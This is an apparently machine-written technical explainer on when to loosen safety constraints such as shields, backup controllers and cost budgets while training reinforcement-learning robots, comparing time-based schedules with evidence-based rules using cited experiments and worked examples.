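# Loosening Safety Constraints During Training: Schedules Based on Time and Schedules Based on Evidence

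## What it means to loosen a constraint on a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Errors are harmless in a video game, but a physical robot can fall over or run into somebody, so engineers usually impose limits by hand on what the program may do while it learns. They set these limits before anyone knows how good the program will become, and many engineers later relax them in stages. A developer can schedule each stage for a set time, or base it on the learner's measured performance or on a statistical argument that the learner is now safe enough, and these methods can allow very different amounts of risk.

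### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is usually described as a series of discrete steps. At each step, the learner observes the state of its environment (for a robot, its position, speed and sensor readings) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a reward, which is a number that may be negative. This setup is called a Markov decision process, and it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the robot reaches its goal, crashes or runs out of time.

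The policy is the learner's current rule for choosing an action in each state. Over many episodes, training changes the policy to raise the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

To find better actions, the learner has to explore, which means trying some actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability ε and the best action found so far otherwise. At the start of training, the learner has little basis for choosing a best action, so it behaves more or less at random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports that a random policy in a maze of traps lasted about 12 steps on average before it crashed.

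### Where the limit sits

A constraint here is a hand-written limit on what the learner may do, imposed from outside the policy. A violation is an event the constraint is meant to prevent, such as a fall or a collision. Engineers apply constraints at different points in the learning loop, and the number they adjust to loosen a constraint depends on where it is applied.

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds one from a safety requirement written in a formal language and a coarse model of what the environment can do. An algorithm turns these into a game against a worst-case environment and computes the states from which a controller can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if the system will remain in those states however the environment responds. It can be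 placed before the learner, where it provides a list of permitted actions (an action mask), or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices with safe ones.

The water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why a shield must plan ahead. The tank holds 100 litres, the inflow is at most 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow could add six more. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct, meaning that it allows no violations provided the model is right. They also prove that it interferes minimally, forbidding an action only when some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation. Computing the shield requires this model.

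A shield can be loosened by applying it less often or by letting it allow more risk. Carr and colleagues apply their shield at each step with some probability, which they lower from 1 to 0. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) use a shield that masks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. They define the risk of an action in a given state as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after taking it, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. They trained agents on a slippery cliff beside lava with thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01, and the threshold determined how far from the lava the agent had to keep. They held each threshold fixed for a whole run, but raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 partway through would loosen the shield.

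Papers differ on whether a higher setting means a looser or a tighter constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a number between 0 and 1, where lower is looser. Its shield allows an action if the action's risk, multiplied by this number, is no greater than the lowest risk among the available actions. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk, and at 0 it blocks nothing.

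A backup controller leaves the learner alone inside a region and takes over outside it. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), the region is all states within a distance d of a nominal pose, which for the paper's simulated walking robots is standing upright. When the robot strays further than d, a separate recovery policy steers it back. Designers set the region conservatively, so the recovery policy takes over far more often than the robot would have fallen without it. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the recovery policy is in control. Loosening the constraint means increasing d.

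A cost budget constrains the learner more indirectly. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the learning algorithm seeks the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost stays within a limit. The budget rules out no particular action. It affects how each update changes the policy, and the learner may exceed it during training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start with a very small budget and raise it towards its target, because they had observed that smaller budgets usually came with smaller bursts of cost.

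| Constraint | What it does | What changes | Looser means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield applied at random (Carr and colleagues) | Blocks unsafe actions on some steps | Probability that the shield applies | Lower |
| Shield with a risk threshold (Pranger and Könighofer) | Masks actions above a set risk | Risk threshold | Higher |
| Backup controller (Daneshmand and colleagues) | Takes over outside a region | Radius of the region | Larger |
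| Cost budget (Sootla and colleagues) | Restricts which policies count as acceptable | Permitted expected cost | Larger |

One setting of any of these numbers is a level, and a relaxation rule decides when the constraint moves to the next looser one.

### Why anyone loosens

A limit written in advance has to allow for the worst case. If the inflow of that water tank never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve would be safe up to 96 litres, and a shield built for 2 litres a second would waste three litres of usable capacity. Carr and colleagues found similar excess caution in one of their test problems, where the shield ruled out moves that had only a very low probability of leading to a collision.

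A tight constraint also limits what the learner can find out. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) compute a shield from data that the learner collects as it goes. They note that an over-conservative shield can stop the exploration that would have produced the data for a better one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) adds that a larger permitted region gives the policy more chance of gathering high-reward data, while everything outside the region stays unknown. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests shielding early in training, then lifting the shield gradually as the policy becomes safe by itself.

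*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained behind a safety filter, without knowing the filter exists, can in the long run perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. Filtering therefore need not hurt learning, which removes one reason for loosening. The main reason remains, because the proof compares the learner only with the best policy that respects the same safe set. If an engineer drew that set too small, the best policy inside it is still worse than the best safe policy overall, and no amount of training recovers the difference. The proof also assumes that the filter stays on at deployment. It doesn't cover how the policy would behave with the filter off, and a policy can come to depend on its filter.

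### The opposite curriculum

Some methods move the limit the other way, from lenient to strict, using much the same techniques and confusingly similar terms. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) studies problems where the cost limit may be higher during training than at deployment. Its example is a rescue worker who will have three minutes in freezing water and practises in warmer water, with a time limit that starts at fifteen minutes and shrinks. Its method, CLiC (Cost-Limit Curriculum), lowers the limit either along a preset curve or once the learner's returns and costs have levelled off within the current limit.

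Two small grid worlds show a benefit and a danger of preset curves that move from a lenient limit to a strict one. In the first grid, the only way to the goal crosses five river tiles, and the limit is exactly five. Two standard algorithms trained under that limit from the start learned to stand still, but both found the crossing with any of the preset curves. In the second grid, the limit is one river tile and a dry detour exists. With the preset curves, both algorithms learned a policy that broke the deployment limit, while strict training from the start found the detour. Dynamic CLiC also solved this grid. On Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robots among hazards, dynamic CLiC raised one algorithm's returns by 40 to 900 per cent and the other's by 15 to 80 per cent. The second algorithm often broke its final limit without a curriculum and continued to do so with one.

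*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that likewise gives the learner extra safety budget early in training and withdraws it later. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) applies the idea to a language model, which learns to solve mathematics problems in fewer and fewer words.

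Whether to tighten or loosen a constraint during training depends on where a violation does harm. An over-long answer in training injures nobody, and neither does a fall in a simulator, so it makes sense to start with a loose constraint and tighten it later. Shperberg and colleagues intend their method for domains with a safe training period. Loosening suits training that can itself do damage, where the early, unskilled policy is the main concern.

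### Three rules for deciding when

Let n be the number of episodes so far. The three relaxation rules then differ in what they compare with a set value before moving the constraint to its next level:

- **Fixed schedule:** loosen when n ≥ N, for some N chosen in advance.
- **Performance threshold:** loosen when p̂ ≤ c, where p̂ is the measured violation rate (or some other score) and c is a cut-off.
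- **Certificate:** loosen when U ≤ p0, where U is an upper confidence bound on the true violation rate.

The tolerance p0 is the highest violation rate per episode that the developer accepts at the next level. The bound U is computed from the data so that, whatever the true rate is, U falls below it with probability at most δ, the error probability. Suppose a robot has had 3 collisions in 400 test episodes and both c and p0 are 0.01. The measured rate is 0.0075, which is below c, so the threshold rule loosens the constraint. The upper bound at δ = 0.05 is about 0.019, which is above p0, so the certificate rule does not loosen it yet.

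Daneshmand and colleagues use a fixed schedule, in which the radius grows in a straight line with the number of training updates. Sootla and colleagues tried preset schedules and also two versions that respond to measured costs: if the cost over the last round of training was well below the budget the budget goes up, and if it was well above, the budget comes down again. (A relaxation rule need not be a one-way street.)

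Brorholt and colleagues come closest to the third rule. Their program estimates a range for the risk of each action. If the range is 10 to 30 per cent and the application can accept a risk of 20 per cent, a cautious shield uses the upper end and blocks the action. If more data narrowed the range to between 12 and 18 per cent, the same shield would allow it. They also consider an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end, so it allows the action immediately and gathers data afterwards. The confidence bound therefore protects against excessive risk only if the rule uses the upper end. Their bounds concern the environment rather than the learned policy, so this method is similar to the certificate but not quite the same.

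### A warehouse robot, and what "bounded risk" can mean

Take a robot that learns to carry goods around a warehouse under a speed cap. The developer would like to raise the cap by one step and will accept p0 = 0.01 collisions per episode at the higher speed. Write p(n) for the robot's unaided risk there: the chance of a collision in one episode at the next cap, with no shield or backup to help, after n episodes of training. Consider two learners, a fast one (A) and a slow one (B):

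p_A(n) = 0.2·exp(−n/1000)

p_B(n) = 0.2·exp(−n/4000)

Both robots start with a collision in one of every five episodes. We set p(n) = 0.01 and find that A reaches the tolerance at n = 1000·ln 20, or about 2,996 episodes, and B at n = 4000·ln 20, or about 11,983. These curves are invented, and smoother than any real learning curve, but they let us calculate the right answer. The developer can't, because they see only the elapsed time and the number of collisions, and they have to choose a rule without knowing whether the robot is A or B.

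People who promise to keep risk "bounded" during such a process may mean several things. The most direct is a bound on the violation rate at each level, so that whenever a cap is in force, the current policy's risk under that cap is at most p0. In the example, this holds at the higher cap if A waits until episode 2,996 and B until episode 11,983. The bound applies to each episode, and limiting the risk of single decisions does not by itself guarantee it. For instance, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues calculates future risk from each state without counting the risk already taken to get there, so small permitted risks can accumulate over a long episode.

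Someone who pays for repairs may care more about the total expected number of violations over training, which is the sum of every episode's risk. Suppose each learner moves to the higher cap exactly when it reaches the tolerance, and keeps improving at the same pace as before. Adding up p(n) from that point on gives about 10 further collisions for A and about 40 for B, even though both had the same collision rate when the cap changed. If the developer had allowed the higher speed from the first episode, the totals would have been about 200 for A and 800 for B.

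Shperberg and colleagues derive a bound of this second kind for one of their algorithms. If the limit changes linearly from its training value to its deployment value, the total cost is at most the number of episodes times the average of the two limits, plus an allowance for how far each policy update can overshoot. For the rescue workers, the first part is nine minutes of cold water per session. A trainer with a fixed maximum for the total can work backwards from it to the starting limit.

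The remaining meaning is the probability of ever making a wrong move, which is a move to a level where the policy's risk exceeds the tolerance. A certificate with error probability δ is meant to bound this probability. The chance of error accumulates over training, so five moves with an error chance of 0.05 each can bring the total to 0.25. The bound also doesn't account for the size of a mistake. Raising the cap at a risk of 0.011 and raising it at 0.2 both count as one wrong move, though the second would wreck much more stock. And the bound covers the policy only at the moment of the move, so a policy that gets worse afterwards can break the per-episode bound even if every decision was correct.

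A developer who never raises the speed cap adds no collisions at the higher speed, but the robot stays slow. Any comparison of relaxation rules therefore has to count the episodes that pass before each rule loosens the constraint, as well as the risk it allows.

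## Fixed schedules: loosening by elapsed time

A fixed schedule may measure elapsed time in hours, training steps, policy updates or episodes, and the learner's behavior cannot speed it up or slow it down.

### The formulas and what they need in advance

Suppose the whole loosening takes a time N, of which n has passed, and write s = n/N for the fraction gone. Most schedules then fit one formula:

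L(n) = L_start + (L_end − L_start)·f(s)

L is the number the developer changes, such as a radius or a cost budget. The function f rises from 0 to 1, and once n reaches N the constraint stays at L_end. The shape of f determines how much of the loosening happens early. The last three columns of the table below give the fraction of the loosening completed at three points (⌊4s⌋ means 4s rounded down to a whole number).

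| Schedule | f(s) | At s = 0.2 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | s | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic | log₁₀(1 + 9s) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Exponential | (10^s − 1)/9 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Four equal steps | ⌊4s⌋/4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The logarithmic schedule does nearly half of the loosening in the first fifth of the time, when the learner is least skilled, while the exponential schedule does most of it late. The base of 10 sets how sharply these two curves bend, and a developer could choose another. A step schedule also needs a number of steps, and with only one step it is the rule n ≥ N.

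Every schedule in the table needs values for L_start, L_end and N before training begins. N is the hardest to choose, because choosing it requires predicting how long the learner will take. Daneshmand and colleagues set N to the total number of updates in the run, and their radius at update u is d₀ + ((u − 1)/N)·d_max. A run of 8 million steps with an update every 8,192 steps has about 976 updates. With that many updates, the radius on one of their robots grows from 0.01 by about 0.0004 at each update. The pace therefore depends on how much training the researchers planned, not on how quickly the robot learns.

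A schedule can be shorter than the run. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, train a robot hand with the help of a guide, which is an older policy learned from recorded data. The guide may act only during the first H steps of an episode, and H shrinks with each training iteration i:

H_i = H₀·(1 − i/N_g), rounded, and 0 once i reaches N_g

The cutoff N_g is fixed in advance, and the new policy acts alone after it. A schedule can be longer than the training run. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained image classifiers on growing sets of examples. Some of their schedules would have needed 1.6 times the length of the run to reach the full set.

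Some schedules appear to do without a horizon. A developer might multiply the probability that a shield applies by 0.999 after every episode and never mention N. But the probability is then 0.37 after 1,000 episodes and 0.05 after 3,000, so choosing the factor is choosing a horizon under another name. (This is exponential decay, which changes fastest at the start, unlike the exponential schedule in the table.)

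The same formulas can also tighten a constraint. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts a cost limit at a multiple of its final value and lowers it linearly over a preset number of epochs, partly because the learner's cost predictions are unreliable early on. The "shield introduction schedule" that He, León and Belardinelli (2021) describe in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* is not a fixed schedule in the sense used here, because a measurement triggers the change. The shield is off at first and turns on once the error of a learned model of the environment stops falling. The shield relies on that model, and a bad early model could label every state unsafe and stop exploration.

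### SafeExplorer's growing safe region

Daneshmand's group tested a linear schedule on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which runs in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs and moves in three dimensions; and the Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. They ran each experiment ten times, changing only the random seed.

Their method, SafeExplorer, modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects a batch of experience and then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. When the recovery policy takes over, the actions in the batch are no longer the learner's own, and the update is biased if it treats them as the learner's. A common correction weights each action by the ratio of the learner's probability of taking it to the recovery policy's. That ratio is undefined here because the recovery policy always picks a single action.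 SafeExplorer instead leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update, although what happens during a recovery still affects how the learner's earlier actions are evaluated. It then adds a separate imitation term, which trains the learner to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

Over a full training run, SafeExplorer averaged 15 falls on HalfCheetah, 866 on Ant and 830 on Go1. Ordinary PPO without a recovery policy averaged 3,899, 37,600 and 17,458, so SafeExplorer reduced falls about 255-fold, 43-fold and 21-fold. However, the recovery policy must be trained first, which also causes falls. If these are all counted toward a single run, the reductions shrink to 21-fold, 2-fold and 2.8-fold, but they are larger when several runs share one recovery policy.

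These totals combine the effects of the schedule, the recovery policy and the new update rule. To isolate the schedule, Daneshmand and colleagues retrained Ant with schedules of different shapes, using a somewhat larger final radius than in the main runs. The linear schedule led to 1,058 falls, a logarithmic one to 1,120, a schedule with four jumps to 5,796, and a constant radius at the full value to 30,305. The linear and logarithmic results are indistinguishable because falls varied widely between seeds (standard deviations of 934 and 752). The constant full radius was nearly as bad as no recovery policy, which led to 33,984 falls in the same tests.

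The four jumps also produced a lower final reward than the linear schedule, 1,601 against 2,938, so their poor result was not a trade of safety for speed. Yu and colleagues avoid sudden stages because each jump abruptly changes the situations that the learner meets. A policy that has coped with one radius may encounter many unfamiliar postures at the next. This could explain the poor result, but the Ant experiment doesn't establish the cause.

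A constant radius below the maximum might have worked as well as a schedule. The next table shows average reward and falls for four constant radii, given as percentages of the maximum, and for the linear schedule used in the main runs.

| Radius | HalfCheetah: reward, falls | Ant: reward, falls | Go1: reward, falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% throughout | 3,053; 1,400 | 990; 4 | 2,852; 2,010 |
| 50% throughout | 2,272; 3,487 | 1,322; 8,233 | 5,409; 390 |
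| 75% throughout | 3,154; 5,038 | 724; 17,854 | 5,558; 813 |
| 100% throughout | 3,904; 3,746 | 469; 25,700 | 5,817; 1,466 |
| Linear schedule | 3,855; 15 | 2,698; 866 | 5,509; 830 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, no constant radius came close to the schedule's combination of high reward and few falls. The tightest radius on Ant produced only 4 falls, but the robot may have mostly stood still. Its reward was 990, about what it would earn by standing still for a full episode, since Ant gives a bonus of 1 for each step on which the robot stays healthy and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

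Go1 is the exception. A constant radius at half the maximum led to 390 falls, compared with 830 for the schedule, with almost the same reward. But that radius is hard to find. Trying each of the four constants once would cause about 4,700 falls on average, more than five times as many as one scheduled run. A cautious developer who chose the tightest setting would not have found it either, and that setting caused 2,010 falls. Control is handed over more often when the region is small, and up to 3 per cent of recoveries fail on Go1, which may partly explain the high number of falls.

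The intervention rate at the end of training also differed between robots. It fell to zero on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Go1 the recovery policy still controlled about 5 per cent of steps, even though the radius had reached its maximum on schedule for all three robots. SafeExplorer keeps the recovery policy available permanently (apart from separate tests with it disabled), so Go1 was still protected when the schedule ended. A schedule that ended by removing the recovery policy would have removed it from Go1 at that point, while it was still intervening.

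The choice of N matters as well as the shape, and slower loosening did not make Ant safer. When Daneshmand's group doubled the run to 16 million steps and stretched the schedule to match, Ant's falls rose from 1,058 to 4,227, while its reward slipped from 2,938 to 2,822. At a constant rate of falling, the total would only have doubled. Falls rose this much even though the radius grew half as fast, which gave the robot twice as much practice at each radius. HalfCheetah gained from the same change. Its reward rose from 4,609 to 5,805, and its falls only from 164 to 210. The spread between seeds is wide, and the longer runs changed two schedules at once, because the size of PPO's learning steps also shrinks over the planned length of a run.

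### Switching a shield off suddenly or gradually

In 2022 Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield completely. They trained a learner on six small grid problems, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot, in which it could see only part of its surroundings. Training lasted 5,000 episodes and used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts the policy after whole episodes. The shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or faded it out by applying it less and less often. The counts below are averages over the six problems.

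| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded learner violated the constraint in 63 per cent of its training episodes. With sudden removal, all 1,867 violations must have come in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47 per cent, because the shield allowed none before then. The thousand shielded episodes had helped, but the policy was still far from safe. Carr and colleagues explain that the learner relies too much on the shield and, after the removal, still has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions.

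Fading led to far fewer violations than sudden removal, 27 against 1,867, but partly because the shield was still blocking many unsafe actions while it faded. If the policy had been as unsafe as it was after sudden removal, and each bad episode had contained one dangerous choice, a shield that faded linearly over 4,000 episodes would have stopped about half of the 1,867 violations. It would have had to stop more than 98 per cent to reach 27. So either the shield faded very late or the policy itself became much safer. The counts after learning, 5 with fading against 502 with sudden removal, favour the second explanation, provided the shield was fully off by then.

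A fading shield plausibly teaches the learner by occasionally letting a forbidden action through, so that the learner receives the penalty for it, while still preventing most of the harm. This means accepting some violations. Carr's group suggest switching off a shield when it is overly conservative, for example where a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

Neither the thousand episodes nor the speed of the fade depended on how well the learner was doing, even though progress varied widely between learners in the same experiments. In the maze of traps, a shielded learner that received only raw observations needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the value of its positions, while one that also received a list of the places it might be in learned quickly. Removing the shield at episode 1,000 would leave the first learner without it about halfway through those 2,000 episodes.

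### A schedule tuned on the wrong robot

The warehouse robots A and B make the problem exact. Suppose that a developer tunes a schedule on the fast learner, A, and raises the speed cap at n = 3,000, just after A has reached the tolerance of 0.01. The developer then uses the schedule on B. At that moment B's risk at the higher speed is

p_B(3000) = 0.2·exp(−3000/4000) ≈ 0.094

or about nine times the tolerance. Adding up each robot's risk over the next 1,000 episodes gives the expected collisions:

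A: 200·(exp(−3) − exp(−4)) ≈ 6

B: 800·(exp(−0.75) − exp(−1)) ≈ 84

By the time B finally reaches the tolerance, it will have had about 338 collisions at the higher speed.

The margin for error is small even for robots much closer to A. Write the risk as p(n) = p_start·exp(−n/τ), where a larger τ means slower learning. The schedule respects the tolerance only if

τ ≤ N / ln(p_start/p0)

which for N = 3,000 gives τ ≤ 1,001. A has τ = 1,000 and just qualifies. A robot that takes 10 per cent longer to learn would move to the higher speed with a risk of 0.013, and one that takes twice as long with a risk of 0.045.

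The conclusion doesn't depend on exponential curves. Suppose the developer has a decreasing curve q(n) that the learner's risk at the next level will never exceed, and sets N at the point where q reaches p0. Then the risk stays within the tolerance from N onwards, and the expected number of later violations is at most the sum of q(n) over the remaining episodes. This bound depends entirely on q and uses nothing observed during the run, so a robot that learned nothing would get the higher speed on the same day as A. A schedule therefore bounds risk only if the learner improves at least as fast as the developer assumed. With several levels, the developer needs such a curve for each one.

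A developer can base the assumption on earlier runs. For example, they might train ten robots, note when each one reaches the tolerance, and set N to the slowest time. If the next robot comes from the same population and does the same job, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the slowest, so the schedule has a 1 in 11 chance of being too fast for the new one. Lowering that chance to 1 in 20 takes nineteen pilot runs. The developer would most want protection when the new robot has worse sensors or works in a busier warehouse, but the calculation fails in those cases.

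The Ant experiments are a less tidy version of A and B. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted two earlier methods, Recovery RL and Safe Legged, to use the same PPO algorithm, recovery policy and growing radius as SafeExplorer. The methods differed in how they learned from steps controlled by the recovery policy. SafeExplorer fell 866 times on average, Recovery RL 51,987 times and Safe Legged 55,202 times. Both adapted methods did worse than PPO with no protection. Their final rewards were below 80, so they had learned almost nothing, but the radius grew anyway. The same schedule clearly produced very different risks, although premature loosening cannot explain all of the falls, because Ant's recovery policy is unreliable and the learners kept returning to states from which it failed.

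A schedule can also be too cautious. If the developer had tuned the schedule on B and raised the cap at episode 12,000, A would have stayed at the lower speed for about 9,000 episodes after it was ready for the higher one. By then, A's risk at the higher speed would have been about one in a million per episode.

### Why developers still use them

A fixed schedule takes a line or two of code. It needs no test episodes and no reliable count of violations, which can be hard to obtain when violations are rare. It is also easy to reproduce because two runs with the same N have the same constraint at every step. The comparison between SafeExplorer and the two adapted methods depended on this consistency. If each method's own results had controlled its radius, the three robots would have trained under different constraints, and the effect of the learning rule would have been harder to isolate.

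Noise also cannot change when a fixed schedule loosens the constraint. A poor policy may go twenty episodes without a collision by luck, and a rule based on collisions could then loosen the constraint too soon. However, a fixed schedule will loosen the constraint on time even after a long run of collisions.

The developer also knows in advance how many episodes the learner will spend at each level, which gives a crude limit on harm without assuming anything about learning speed. If the warehouse robot's collision risk at the higher speed never exceeds 0.2 per episode, the expected number of collisions over 1,000 episodes is at most 200, even if the robot never improves. The limit is useful only when the developer can tolerate the worst case, which may be true for a robot that drops cardboard boxes.

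A fixed schedule is no longer simple if the developer has to search for a good one. Wu and colleagues compared 180 schedules for image classifiers, each with three orderings of the examples and three repeats, and found no significant improvement over ordinary training when there was plenty of training time. Their failed attempts used up only computing time, but a similar search on a physical robot would cause falls, and the best schedule for one robot might not suit the next.

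Many of these advantages remain when elapsed time is only one part of the rule. In Yu and colleagues' method, the schedule sets the latest step at which the guide may act, but at each step before that, the choice between the guide and the new policy depends on estimated costs and the episode's remaining cost budget. They add this check because limiting the guide's time does not by itself prevent unsafe actions. A developer could similarly use N as a minimum wait, keeping the speed cap in place until episode 3,000 and then raising it only if the robot also passes a test. The wait gives delayed harm some time to appear, as waiting periods do in drug trials, and the test would keep B at the lower speed if it could detect a risk of 0.094.

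## What a learner fails to learn while it is protected

The result of such a test depends on whether the shield is on. Suppose robot B takes it at episode 3,000, when its unaided risk at the higher speed is 0.094, with a shield that stops 95 per cent of the collisions it would otherwise have. The measured rate is then 0.094 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005, half the tolerance, so B passes, but the developer has measured the robot and the shield together. A policy that is safe only with its shield is dependent on it, like the learner that kept crashing after Carr and colleagues suddenly switched its shield off.

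### How a shield hides mistakes

Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching a shelf where its shield permits at most 0.5 metres a second. The learner proposes 2 metres a second, but the shield sends 0.5 to the motors, so the robot passes safely and the learner receives the reward for a safe pass. In the simplest set-up, the training algorithm records that reward for the proposal of 2. A proposal of 0.5 or 0.6 would have received the same reward, and the shield prevented the collision that would have taught the learner the difference, so nothing in the data favours the slower speeds.

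Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study shields that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions then lead to the same safe action and earn the same return, however far from safe they were. They call this action aliasing.

Aliasing can particularly harm algorithms that train a critic, a second network that estimates the return from each action. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) explain that a critic can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter corrected their consequences. They trained teams of simulated robots to reach goals without hitting obstacles or each other. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, robots trained behind a filter collided in 98 per cent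 of episodes when run without it.

Gadipudi and colleagues also point out that a collision-prevention filter keeps the robots out of most situations in which they are about to collide, so the training data contains almost no examples of them. Without the filter, the robots get into those situations, and the policy has to act with little training for them.

### Agents tested with and without protection

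Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for dependence on run-time assurance, their term for a shield that monitors the learner's control signals and overrides unsafe ones. They trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. They used ten random seeds for each configuration and ran every trained agent 100 times, testing both with and without run-time assurance.

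In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must arrive at no more than 0.2 metres a second. Run-time assurance enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres a second at 100 metres. Some agents also received a penalty whenever it intervened, which in docking was 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for success. The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO and one type of run-time assurance. This type simulates a backup controller ahead of time and hands over control if the proposed action would leave the backup unable to keep the system safe.

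| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, assurance on | Success, assurance off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In 2D docking, agents trained without a penalty scored higher in the protected tests than agents trained with one (0.92 to 0.73), but they did worse on their own. A developer who looked only at the protected tests would have preferred them. The penalty reduced the agents' dependence on run-time assurance in 2D, and in 3D the agents trained with the penalty were about as successful without run-time assurance as with it.

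Hamilton and colleagues report that only some of the agents in an affected configuration became dependent on run-time assurance, and that which ones did depended on the random seed. They cite the larger standard deviations as evidence. This is weak evidence for success rates, because any yes-or-no outcome with a mean of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47, however the failures are divided among the agents. But in 2D docking, the standard deviation of the returns also rose, from 0.39 with run-time assurance to 15.39 without it. If the seed matters this much, a developer can't test one robot and assume that another trained the same way will also work without run-time assurance.

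Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. It was least common with the type of run-time assurance that switched to a backup controller only at the edge of a predefined safe region. Hamilton's group suggest that intervening late lets the agent explore more. Agents trained without run-time assurance, but penalized for each violation, were consistently among the best when tested without it. Where violations in training do no harm, as in a simulator, a developer may get better results by training without a shield.

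### How far the protected and unprotected returns can differ

Daneshmand and colleagues derive a limit on how much return a policy can lose when it has to act without its recovery policy:

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2·r_max·β/(1 − γ)²

J is the expected return when the learner acts alone, and J_mix is the expected return when the recovery policy takes over outside the safe region. r_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and γ is the discount factor. β is the share of steps that the learner would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone, with later steps counting for less.

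The proof compares the two ways of acting state by state. Inside the region, the learner is in control either way, so these states add nothing to the difference. Outside it, every expected return has magnitude at most r_max/(1 − γ), so two returns differ by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ). Multiplying this limit by β, the share of steps where a difference is possible, and by 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all the steps, gives the bound.

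The bound is loose. With r_max = 10 and γ = 0.99, it multiplies β by 200,000. At β = 0.01 it therefore allows a gap of 2,000, which is the largest gap that discounted rewards of this size could produce anyway. For this reason, Daneshmand's group uses the bound only to argue that a smaller β means a smaller possible gap. The bound also applies to lost reward and does not directly limit falls.

A developer cannot observe β during training because the recovery policy steers the learner back as soon as it leaves the region. The developer therefore can't see where the learner would have gone by itself or how long it would have stayed outside, but can observe the intervention rate.

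The usual argument for deriving an upper bound on β from the intervention rate doesn't give a useful bound for SafeExplorer. The argument adds a term for how much the learner and the recovery policy disagree. SafeExplorer's recovery policy always picks a single action, while the learner spreads its probability over a continuous range, so by the standard measure they disagree completely in every state outside the region. The added term then comes to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, but β is a share and can't exceed 1 anyway. Daneshmand and colleagues sketch possible repairs, such as adding noise to the recovery policy, but leave the problem open.

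### The intervention rate as evidence

Every four updates, they also ran five episodes with the recovery policy disabled to measure unaided performance directly. The table shows the results averaged over the last fifth of training and over ten seeds.

| Robot | Intervention rate | Return with recovery | Return alone | Falls per episode alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.000 | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.00 |
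| Ant | 0.000 | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 0.048 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 0.39 |

Ant's recovery policy had almost stopped intervening, and the robot's return was the same with or without protection. But without protection, the robot still fell about once every eight episodes, which is twelve times the tolerance in the warehouse example.

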